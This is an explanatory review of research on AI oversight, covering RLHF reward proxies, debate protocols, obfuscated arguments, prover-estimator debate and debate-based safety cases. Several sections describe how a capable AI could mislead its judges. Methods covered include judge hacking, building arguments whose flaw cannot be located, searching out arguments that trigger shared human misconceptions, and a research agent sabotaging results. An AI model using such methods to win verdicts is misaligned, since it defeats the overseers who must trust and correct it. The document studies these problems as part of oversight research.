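# Can human-derived overseers resist persuasion by more capable AI systems?

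## What a human-derived overseer is, and what it means to argue one out of its judgment

An overseer reads what an AI system produces, such as an answer, a piece of code or a safety report, and decides whether it is acceptable. Companies that build AI systems depend on these decisions. An overseer is human-derived if it is a person, a group of people, or a model that reproduces or stands in for human judgment. Oversight becomes harder when the AI system knows more than its overseer or argues better.

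Human judgment enters at nearly every stage of building a model. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, trace it from the choice of training data, through learning from people's preferences, to audits of finished systems and supervision of systems in use. Some of these judgments become training rewards, which shape how the next version behaves, and others determine whether a system is released. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI, meaning one whose behaviour departs from what people want, before anyone catches the error. It warns that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks people find hard to supervise.

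Tasks whose results people cannot easily judge are already common. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gives the example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. "Scalable oversight" is the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method, known as RLHF, into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and fit another model, the reward model, to those preferences. Third, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

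The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as the common choice for pairwise comparisons. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

An answer that people pick 73% of the time therefore scores one point above its rival. The formula has no term for truth, so the answer earns the same point whether people picked it because it was right or because it sounded right. This is why Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". RLHF is now only one part of training. Developers also use rewards from programs that check answers automatically, so human-derived overseers matter most where no such program exists or where it checks too little.

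In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the judgment. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a weaker language model reads a stronger model's work and assigns the reward. The basic difficulty, according to the blog post on the same experiments, is that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the intended task better, and judge hacking is the kind that exploits a judge's systematic errors. Unlike a person who falls for a bad argument once, a judge with a consistent weakness in a training loop rewards the system each time it exploits that weakness.

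### The kinds of overseer, and what each inherits

The simplest overseer is one person. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda says a single rater may bring idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots to a verdict. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) adds anchoring, where an early number pulls later estimates towards it, and satisficing, where people stop searching once something looks good enough. Satisficing is a worry for oversight because a long technical answer offers many places to stop. Even professionally trained judges show anchoring, hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning, according to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

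A panel cancels some of its members' errors, but only those that differ from member to member. If three people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If the same argument fools all three on the same questions, the figure stays at 60%. A panel therefore adds little protection against an argument that persuades nearly everyone.

A reward model inherits its raters' errors and adds others through imperfect fitting. One familiar example is length bias, in which longer answers score better than their content deserves. Lambert mentions it among the unexpected problems of RLHF. A typical reward model also only takes in a text and returns a number, so it cannot ask a follow-up question as a suspicious person would.

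Developers and researchers can also prompt or train a general model to imitate a person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote false general beliefs into the instructions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, such as the belief that supersonic aircraft have never existed. They then asked the model to choose between two more specific statements on the topic. It chose correctly about 13% of the time, compared with 85% when no belief was injected. So a model can take on a person's errors thoroughly, but it is much less clear whether it then changes its mind as a person would. Carro and colleagues also instructed the model to revise its view if it met strong enough reasons, and they concede that some of what they measured may be instruction-following rather than a change of belief.

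Finally, a weaker model that developers trust may stand in for people without imitating anyone in particular. It is connected to human judgment through the human writing and feedback used in its training. Unlike a person, it also resembles the system it judges. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and the model it supervised had similar architectures and training data, and that oversight may fail in qualitatively different ways when humans supervise superhuman AI. The similarity could help a judge recognize tricks that would fool a person, but it could equally give both models the same blind spots.

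### Persuasion, manipulation and plain information

Philosophers and AI researchers usually separate good persuasion from bad by how it works. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that its target could in theory resist. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the target's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Coercion works by threat and does not count as persuasion. A later Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), adds the test that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives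 the target's scrutiny.

The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is blurry, and El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their own distinction is hard to sustain in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. But nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, and most people still call them manipulative. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents influencing one another, does not count factual argument or accurately cited evidence as persuasion, while El-Sayed and colleagues would count both as rational persuasion. Accurate information can also influence people through how it is presented. More patients agree to an operation when the surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate than when the surgeon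 quotes a 10% fatality rate, and a speaker can mislead with only true facts by choosing which ones to mention.

An overseer's final verdict is more useful to record than the persuasion tactics used on it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 model judges with and without an explanation attached to the answer under review. Their rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points when the answer came with a plain, plausible explanation, and by 12.5 points when the explanation was a deliberate attempt to persuade. The attempt to persuade added nothing on average, and a filter for flattery, false urgency and appeals to authority would have missed the plain explanations.

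### Counting the changes of mind that help and the ones that hurt

A good overseer should be willing to change its verdict. If it never does, it can't learn from an AI system that knows more than it does, and people build strong AI systems partly for that knowledge.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) shows that training a model only to resist persuasion can make it less accurate. The study tested models on dialogues about trivia questions. In half, the model had the right answer and its partner argued for a wrong one; in the other half, the roles were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, kept its right answers 27% of the time and accepted corrections 59% of the time. After training only to resist, it kept 55% of its right answers but accepted just 19% of corrections, and its overall accuracy fell from 43% to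 37%. Training on a balance of both kinds of dialogue instead raised its accuracy to 61%.

Two rates capture this. The misleading rate m is the share of initially right judges whom the argument moves to a wrong answer. The correction rate c is the share of initially wrong judges whom it moves to the right one. If a judge starts with accuracy a, then

accuracy afterwards = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)c.

The first term counts the right verdicts that the judge keeps after hearing the argument, and the second counts the wrong ones that the judge corrects. If a judge is right 60% of the time, with m = 0.2 and c = 0.3, then of every 100 verdicts the judge keeps 48 of the 60 that were right and corrects 12 of the 40 that were wrong. The judge has changed 24 verdicts but is still right 60% of the time.

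| Starting accuracy a | Misleading rate m | Correction rate c | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The last two rows have the same m and c as the first, but the weak judge gains 15 points while the strong one loses 15, because the strong judge has more right answers to lose. Setting the gains equal to the losses shows that listening raises accuracy only if a is below c / (c + m). The same arithmetic applies when a model reviews its own work. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that one self-checking method corrected 40.8% of a model's wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones, so by this formula the method raises accuracy only if the model starts out right less than about 84% of the time.

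The formula also shows when a protection improves accuracy. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied model judges that investigate before they rule, and exposed them to cues that could sway the verdict. An instruction to guard against such cues cut harmful changes of verdict from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful changes from 30% to 12%. With these rates as m and c, the instruction raises accuracy only for a judge who starts out right more than about 58% of the time. It raises accuracy by nearly seven points at a = 0.8 and lowers it by about 2.5 points at a = 0.5.

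Some studies report only what share of all changed verdicts went the wrong way. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), which put model judges under increasing pressure to change their verdicts, that share was 56–63% at the first five levels of pressure and 70% at the sixth. Any share above half means that accuracy fell, but this can happen even when wrong judges are easier to move than right ones. For example, with a = 0.8, m = 0.1 and c = 0.3, wrong judges are three times as movable, yet 57% of the changes are for the worse. The two rates also don't distinguish lucky corrections from earned ones. A judge that simply defers to a cue will be corrected when the cue happens to be right and misled when it is wrong, and *Grounded but Not Immune* attributes 29% of helpful changes to this kind of over-trust.

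### Debate, consultancy and the capability gap

To measure this, researchers need questions with known answers, a judge, and at least one advocate, which is an AI system that argues to the judge for an answer. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In the version that Carro and colleagues ran, both advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. In a consultancy, a single advocate argues unopposed for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. Experimenters commonly assign the answer so that the advocate argues for the wrong one half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies open consultancy, in which the advocate picks the answer itself and so argues for a wrong one only when it is mistaken.

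Neither result means much unless we know how the judge would have done alone. Some researchers test this in a separate condition, where the judge answers the question without a debate. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer before the debate and again after it. This design yields m and c, whereas a separate condition shows only whether average accuracy differs. However, people who have just committed to an answer may cling to it.

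The judge must also be at a disadvantage to the advocates, or the experiment will be of little use for studying how to oversee stronger systems. Researchers create this disadvantage, called the capability gap, either by hiding something from the judge, typically a text that the advocates can read and quote, or by choosing a weaker judge, such as a smaller model or a person with no expertise in the subject. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) formalizes the weaker-judge approach. Each party has a capability, accuracy when answering alone rises with capability, and the judge is less capable than at least one adviser.

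An advocate can close an information gap by quoting the right passage, because a judge of ordinary intelligence will then see the point, but quoting can't close a gap in understanding. The formal definition also covers only skill at the task. It leaves out a system that is far better than its judge at arguing but no better at being right, which is about the worst case an overseer could face.

There are three competing views on how overseers will fare as the capability gap widens. The optimistic view, which goes back to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, is that overseers will resist persuasion when an equally capable opponent contests every claim, because lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Sceptics answer that a capable enough system can mislead any human-derived judge, because exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw,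 a point made in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. The third view is that overseers should check claims instead of weighing arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) supports this approach, since it found that debate helped only judges who treated a critic's speeches as claims to verify.

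## The case that overseers hold when every claim is contested

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way of training AI systems. Two advocates take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One advocate's win is the other's loss. Nobody assigns them sides, so they can give the same answer.

In the paper's example, two advocates advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who heard only Alice would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason.

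### What the argument asks of the judge

The strongest form of the argument that lying is harder than refuting a lie is that a liar has to support a false answer with further statements, at least one of which must also be false. An equally capable opponent would find the false statement and attack it. The liar would then have to support that statement with others, at least one of them false, and so on until the dispute is about something small enough for the judge to check, at which point the liar loses. A capable advocate would foresee this, so it would do better by telling the truth from the start.

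This works only if the opponent can find the lie. Irving and colleagues accept that an advocate much stronger than its opponent could tell lies the opponent can't refute, so they propose having a model debate a copy of itself. The judge may still be far weaker than both. But two copies of a model also share blind spots, and the judge won't hear about a flaw that both miss. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that real debates will have two equally able advocates, one of them truthful.

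The judge must also let one exposed falsehood decide the whole debate. This rule keeps debates short, but people don't normally listen that way. Suppose Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. Bob should lose, but Irving and colleagues expect that a judge may be tempted to keep believing the moving point. The rule also works poorly for conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that advocates state their confidence in each piece, so that a weak point counts as a flaw only if its advocate overstated it.

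The judge has to get the last point of the debate right, but doesn't necessarily have to understand the rest. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to one inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. If both advocates agree that every object of a certain kind is unique, and that this object is of that kind, the judge can conclude that it is unique. They expect the example to leave readers uneasy. They also worry about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. The advocates might both take for granted something the judge rejects, and a debate that follows a single line of argument may never return to it. They think that above some level of judging ability, only the advocates' own ability limits what debate can do, but they leave it to experiments to determine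 whether people reach that level.

Finally, training has to lead both advocates to the honest strategy and keep them there. Two honest advocates might lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one of them could win for a while by lying again.

### Why a weak judge can settle a hard question

The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that can be solved in polynomial time. If one advocate gives it a proof, it can also confirm answers it could not have found itself. Finding the factors of a very long number is hard, for example, but anyone with a computer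 can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check.

Many questions have no such proof, as far as anyone knows. To show that a move in the board game Go wins, an advocate would have to show that every reply loses, and there are too many replies to list. A strong opponent solves this by playing the best reply it can find. Each extra turn lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

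Counting prime numbers, an example from the 2018 paper, shows how this works. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26, with 15 in the lower half and 11 in the upper half. The lower figure is right and the upper one should be 10, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice now has to split her 11 between 51–75 and 76–100, which contain six and four primes. At least one of her new figures must be wrong, and Bob points to it. After at most seven halvings she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. The judge only had to check that her figures added up and test one number. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, far too many to count one by one, the same debate takes about 100 rounds.

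One flawed step defeats a long argument here because the total depends on every step. Bob doesn't have to offer a better count or answer Alice's other claims.

Computer scientists have known since 1992 that a single advocate can prove any claim in PSPACE to a polynomial-time judge by answering the judge's random questions. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain that this works only for questions with exact mathematical definitions. It fails if some steps consist of asking a person for a judgment, as they would in most oversight. Having two advocates compete makes such questions checkable again.

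### An experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough to test the idea, so Irving and colleagues used images. Their judge was a small classifier that received only a few pixels from the strokes of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest advocate and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, three each, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels in total, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

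The liar had to choose its false digit before play began. When it could instead change its answer during the game, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most successful lies involved particular digits, such as claiming that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. According to the paper, this is likely because advocates could reveal only pixels inside the strokes, so the honest one could not show the gap in a 5 that rules out an 8.

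This is good evidence that an honest opponent can counter misleading selections of true facts. But the advocates could not invent pixels, and the judge had no prior opinions or emotions to exploit. The experiment also compares debate with random pixels, so it can't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent and how much from the honest advocate's choice of informative pixels.

### What a debate costs the advocates and the judge

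The 2018 result assumes that both advocates have unlimited computing power. Real systems don't, and for them lying might take less computation than refuting a lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solved part of this problem in 2023 with a method called doubly-efficient debate. In their protocols, the honest advocate beats a liar with unlimited computing power while doing little more work than solving the problem would take. The number of questions people have to answer stays fixed however long the task is.

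In the basic method, one advocate writes out its whole chain of reasoning and the other points to one step as a mistake. The judge checks only that step. If the task is to draft a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, human raters read a few sentences instead of the whole document. Each advocate can also cross-examine its opponent by questioning separate copies of it, which cannot coordinate their answers. This makes a false story harder to keep consistent.

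People disagree on questions of judgment, so the advocates predict what share of people will agree with a claim. Suppose one advocate is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study because of a flaw in the method, and predicts that three-quarters of people would call the study flawed. If the other advocate objects, human raters answer the question, and the first advocate wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. The number of raters needed grows with the square of a sensitivity factor, which measures how much small shifts in people's answers can change the final result.

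Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that step, and the two inputs it came from. For a computation of m steps, this takes log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The paper's headline figure of around 20 bits for a question a million bits long is the minimum when the answer depends on every bit. Harder questions can need several times as many, which is still very little for a judge to read.

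A persuasive advocate has little opportunity to mislead a judge who only checks whether one step follows from two others. However, the 2026 theorem again assumes advocates with unlimited computing power, as well as a judge who always does the check correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed judges who are wrong about some questions as an open problem in 2023. Their protocols also require one advocate to write out an entire argument that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough time.

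### Arguments too big to refute

Writing out the whole argument is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-checkable version is far too long to produce. The advocates then have to break the claim into parts and explore only one branch, as in the prime-counting debate. This allows obfuscated arguments, in which neither the judge nor the opponent can find the flaw.

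Researchers at OpenAI came across the problem in 2019, in debates between people about physics puzzles. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters in free-form debates dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. When the rules made each round focus on one claim, dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous wording, which cross-examination helped to counter. But they could still present a very large argument with a small flaw. If the honest debater knew that something was wrong but couldn't say where, the rules treated the argument as sound. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments, and said they had no fix.

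The number 8,633 makes a small example. It is 89 × 97, but Alice claims that it is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, here about 92.9, so she supports her claim with three others:

- 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 31.
- It has no factor from 32 to 61.
- It has no factor from 62 to 92.

Only the last of Alice's three claims is false. Bob can run a quick test that shows a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. He then knows that Alice is wrong, but not which claim to attack.

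With a number this small, Bob could find the answer by trying a few divisions. But if the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes, no published method would find the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so Bob has to guess. If Alice splits the range in three each time, his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is one in 59,049, and he loses as soon as he attacks a true claim. Alice doesn't know the factors either, but she doesn't need them to make her argument. So equal ability is not enough to make lies refutable, because a false argument can be easy to build even when it is practically impossible for anyone to find the mistake in it.

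### Giving the opponent the right to be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, answer this with different rules. One advocate, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part of it is to be true and never has to locate a flaw. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
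2. The prover bets that the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover breaks the current claim into subclaims that together settle it.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together (for example, that exactly one is false).
5. If these imply a different probability for the current claim, the prover gains when it bet in the right direction and loses when it bet in the wrong one. The amount depends on the size of the gap, and the estimator gets the opposite reward.
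6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim.
7. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Alice's trick now gains her almost nothing. Suppose she uses ten ranges. Bob says exactly one of her claims is false, and each has a 10% chance of being the false one. To gain, Alice has to pick a claim that Bob is badly wrong about, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. The claim she picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about 0.01.

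The same rule could also hurt an honest prover. If many small doubts were enough to defeat any argument, the estimator could defeat true ones by being slightly unsure of everything. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable, with a smaller ρ meaning greater stability, if whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

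Suppose 12 studies test a drug and eight find that it works. Reversing two of the eight would leave a tie. If those two are picked at random, each positive study has a one-in-four chance of being reversed, but the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. A proof of 100 steps that fails if any step fails is more fragile. If one step at random is wrong, each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one, but the proof always fails, so ρ is 100. Alice's argument about factors is equally fragile. A prover who used it honestly, for a number that really is prime, would also tend to lose and would have to find a sturdier argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss of usefulness because the protocol can't separate true arguments from false ones when they are this fragile, and this way it doesn't reward the lie.

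Their guarantees have limits. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. The result holds on average across questions, so a judge may still get a particular debate wrong. The bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that factor alone is over a billion. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for building one needs the true answers at every stage, so developers can't follow it and have to hope that training finds something similar.

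Chen and colleagues use a similar condition to remove the need for the second advocate. They assume that a computation's result stays the same even if a small share of its human judgments are wrong. The judge can then make random spot checks. For example, if changing the result takes at least 5% false answers, 60 random checks will catch at least one about 95% of the time. Their full protocols are more complicated because later questions can depend on earlier answers. To make a task this robust, they suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer, though that won't help against an error that most people share.

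### A first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover and estimator, using multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Both roles started from the same small Llama model, which had one billion parameters in the main experiment and three or eight billion in further runs. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. The estimator was trained on the gap between its probabilities and the stronger models' verdicts, and the prover on the rewards it earned in debates.

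Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend. The prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, and its average reward was mostly negative, though it stayed near zero with the larger models. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's guesses were all close to 50%.

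Guan and Hou conclude that a model can't necessarily learn from incentives that are right in theory. They call the failure structural and not just a matter of scale, which is hard to establish with such small models, short training and shallow debates. They say that the results do not refute the framework, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. But a prover that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't reach the situation the theory describes, and we can't assume that training will get it there.

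### A safety case that depends on the judges

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a somewhat superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre that developers reset between tasks. The developer has to defend four claims:

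- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives wrong answers only rarely.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
- The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The fourth claim fails wherever one or two bad actions could do great harm, so the sketch covers only low-stakes settings. The first claim needs evidence that the agent isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward, and there is no robust way to get that evidence yet. Buhl and colleagues judge the overall argument "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes such work more generally for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. It argues that alignment researchers tend to use safety cases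 to justify systems they have already built.

The second claim rests on human judges. According to Buhl and colleagues, random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones, such as a bias toward accepting a certain kind of false claim, won't. The developer must therefore show that people's systematic errors stay within some bound. Because people can't judge every debate, a model will imitate them, and the developer must also show that the model's systematic errors are bounded and that it isn't misrepresenting human judgment on purpose. A prover might also use one term in two senses in different subclaims, which a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice.

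Developers could measure judges' errors in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but the results might not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. They suggest choosing judges carefully, giving them better tools, and letting advocates block claims that people tend to misjudge. They don't yet know how much systematic error would be too much.

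## The case that a capable enough system can mislead any human-derived judge

Supporters of debate hope to show that judges' systematic errors stay within some bound. Sceptics doubt that a bound measured on ordinary questions would hold against a system that searches for the exceptions. Their argument has five premises:

1. Human judgment has systematic errors, meaning that many people go wrong in the same way on the same questions.
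2. Some arguments trigger these errors.
3. A strong optimiser, a system that searches for whatever wins verdicts, will find those arguments.
4. An honest opponent can't always undo their effect.
5. Models derived from human judgment inherit the errors.

If all five premises hold, every human-derived judge faces some questions on which a capable enough advocate can win with a false answer. We can't infer from them whether that is one question in a million or most of the questions that matter.

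Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out much of this argument in posts collected on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page, beginning with two in December 2018. Dai argues that people, like AI systems, may behave badly in situations unlike those that shaped them, and calls these weaknesses "human safety problems". Irving and Askell (2019) raise a similar worry in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* about debate, a method Irving helped invent. They expect debate to help a strong judge overcome biases but to make a weak judge's biases worse, because the advocates would learn to exploit them.

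### Errors that people share

Voudouris and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgment that shifts with context, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to verify the AI's work. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the human overseer is fast becoming the weak point in supervision as AI outputs get longer and more strategically optimised.

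The sceptical argument needs mistakes that are shared and predictable, since scattered ones cancel out on a large panel.

Judges who are each right 60% of the time and decide by majority vote could have different patterns of error. In one case, they have a 60% chance of being right on every question and err independently. In the other, they also average 60%, but they have a 70% chance on four-fifths of the questions and only a 20% chance on the remaining fifth, where most people hold the same misconception.

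| Judges on the panel | Accuracy with no misconception | Accuracy with a misconception on a fifth of questions | Accuracy within that fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 10% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 1% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | Almost 0% |

Small panels look the same in both cases. With 101 judges, the scattered errors nearly cancel out, but the misconception keeps accuracy at 80% however many judges are added. On the affected fifth of questions, a larger panel does worse than a single judge. Irving and Askell make the same point using Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about how majority voting makes weakly good judgments strong and weakly bad ones worse. The last column is the relevant one if an advocate can choose the question or find an argument that gives people a misconception about it.

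UK AISI asks whether giving more weight to confident judges would help. It would if people were less confident when wrong, but it would give more influence to any misconception that people hold confidently. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate and similar methods don't yet have a good way to combine correlated evidence.

Perhaps developers can find or train people who make fewer systematic errors. Irving and Askell hope for "superjudges" of debate, citing Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals and stayed ahead for years. Ordinary forecasters who received brief training in probability were still doing better because of it one to two years later. Unlike researchers who study people in everyday life, developers can select judges, train them and drop the ones who do badly.

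But forecasters eventually learn what happened, whereas debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up. Irving and Askell concede that they don't know whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. An advocate in training also adapts to the weaknesses of its judge, unlike the world events that forecasters predict.

### Arguments that trigger the errors

The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes Dai's suggestion that we think of a person as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. Dai suspects that some arguments affect people's reasoning and values the way adversarial examples affect a model. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately searched for because they lead a model to a wrong answer. For example, an image classifier may do well on ordinary photographs but fail when somebody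 changes a few pixels. This suspicion led Dai to a more pessimistic picture, in which people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible inputs, rather than just having rare bugs.

The comparison with image classifiers may be too pessimistic. Classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to ones they handle well, whereas explicit human reasoning has worked in physics, law and other fields far from anything our ancestors met. People can also notice that an argument feels wrong and slow down. Dai agrees that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but points out that both can fail in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe. Human persuaders have led large groups into cults and conspiracy theories despite this safeguard.

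I don't think there is much doubt that misleading arguments exist, since people are sometimes talked out of right answers. The dispute is over whether such arguments exist for important questions and still mislead judges under the rules of a debate. Irving and Askell suggest restricting advocates to styles that people judge well, perhaps calm, factual statements, though they allow that more emotional debates might be easier to judge. They also suggest refusing to use AI answers on topics where people judge badly. Both remedies require developers to know when people judge badly.

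### What a strong optimiser finds

Suppose one argument in a million would lead a particular judge to the wrong verdict. An advocate that picks arguments at random will almost never use one. An advocate that tries ten million and keeps whatever works has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one. This search helps only if the judge's errors are systematic. If the judge erred at random, an argument that won once would be no more likely than any other to win again, so the search would find nothing it could reuse.

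Dai thinks success is easier to measure for a system that manipulates people than for one that defends them. The manipulator only has to check whether its target now accepts the claim, while the defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. People could protect themselves by refusing to listen to anyone, but then they would also stop learning from others.

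An optimiser can mislead a judge without intending to. Irving and Askell note that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth other than which answers people call best. Dai worries that even a system trying to help could produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, particularly if people ask it for persuasive arguments.

The search may be harder than it looks from the numbers. At one minute per verdict, ten million human verdicts would take one person 19 years without sleep. Honest arguments also win debates. If they are common and effective, training might settle on them long before it comes across a rare misleading one, leaving little pressure to search further.

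Consulting the judge becomes easy, however, when a model stands in for the person, as it must in any large training run. Training also makes small changes in whatever direction raised the reward last time, so it doesn't search at random. Training a model on its own verdicts assumes that those verdicts track correctness, and Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, finds that this assumption fails for structural reasons. So the third premise is most plausible where the judge is easy to consult and honest arguments don't already win, as on questions where the truth is hard to explain.

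### When an honest opponent isn't enough

Supporters of debate can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, because they think misleading a judge is harder than exposing an attempt to do so. But Irving and Askell write that a judge with strong confirmation bias might accept misleading sources and refuse to hear why they are wrong. They suspect that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but call this only an intuition. The threshold could differ from question to question, so that even strong judges would fail on many. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides some evidence that debate can also help weak judges. In its training experiments, an extra turn largely made up for a weakened judge.

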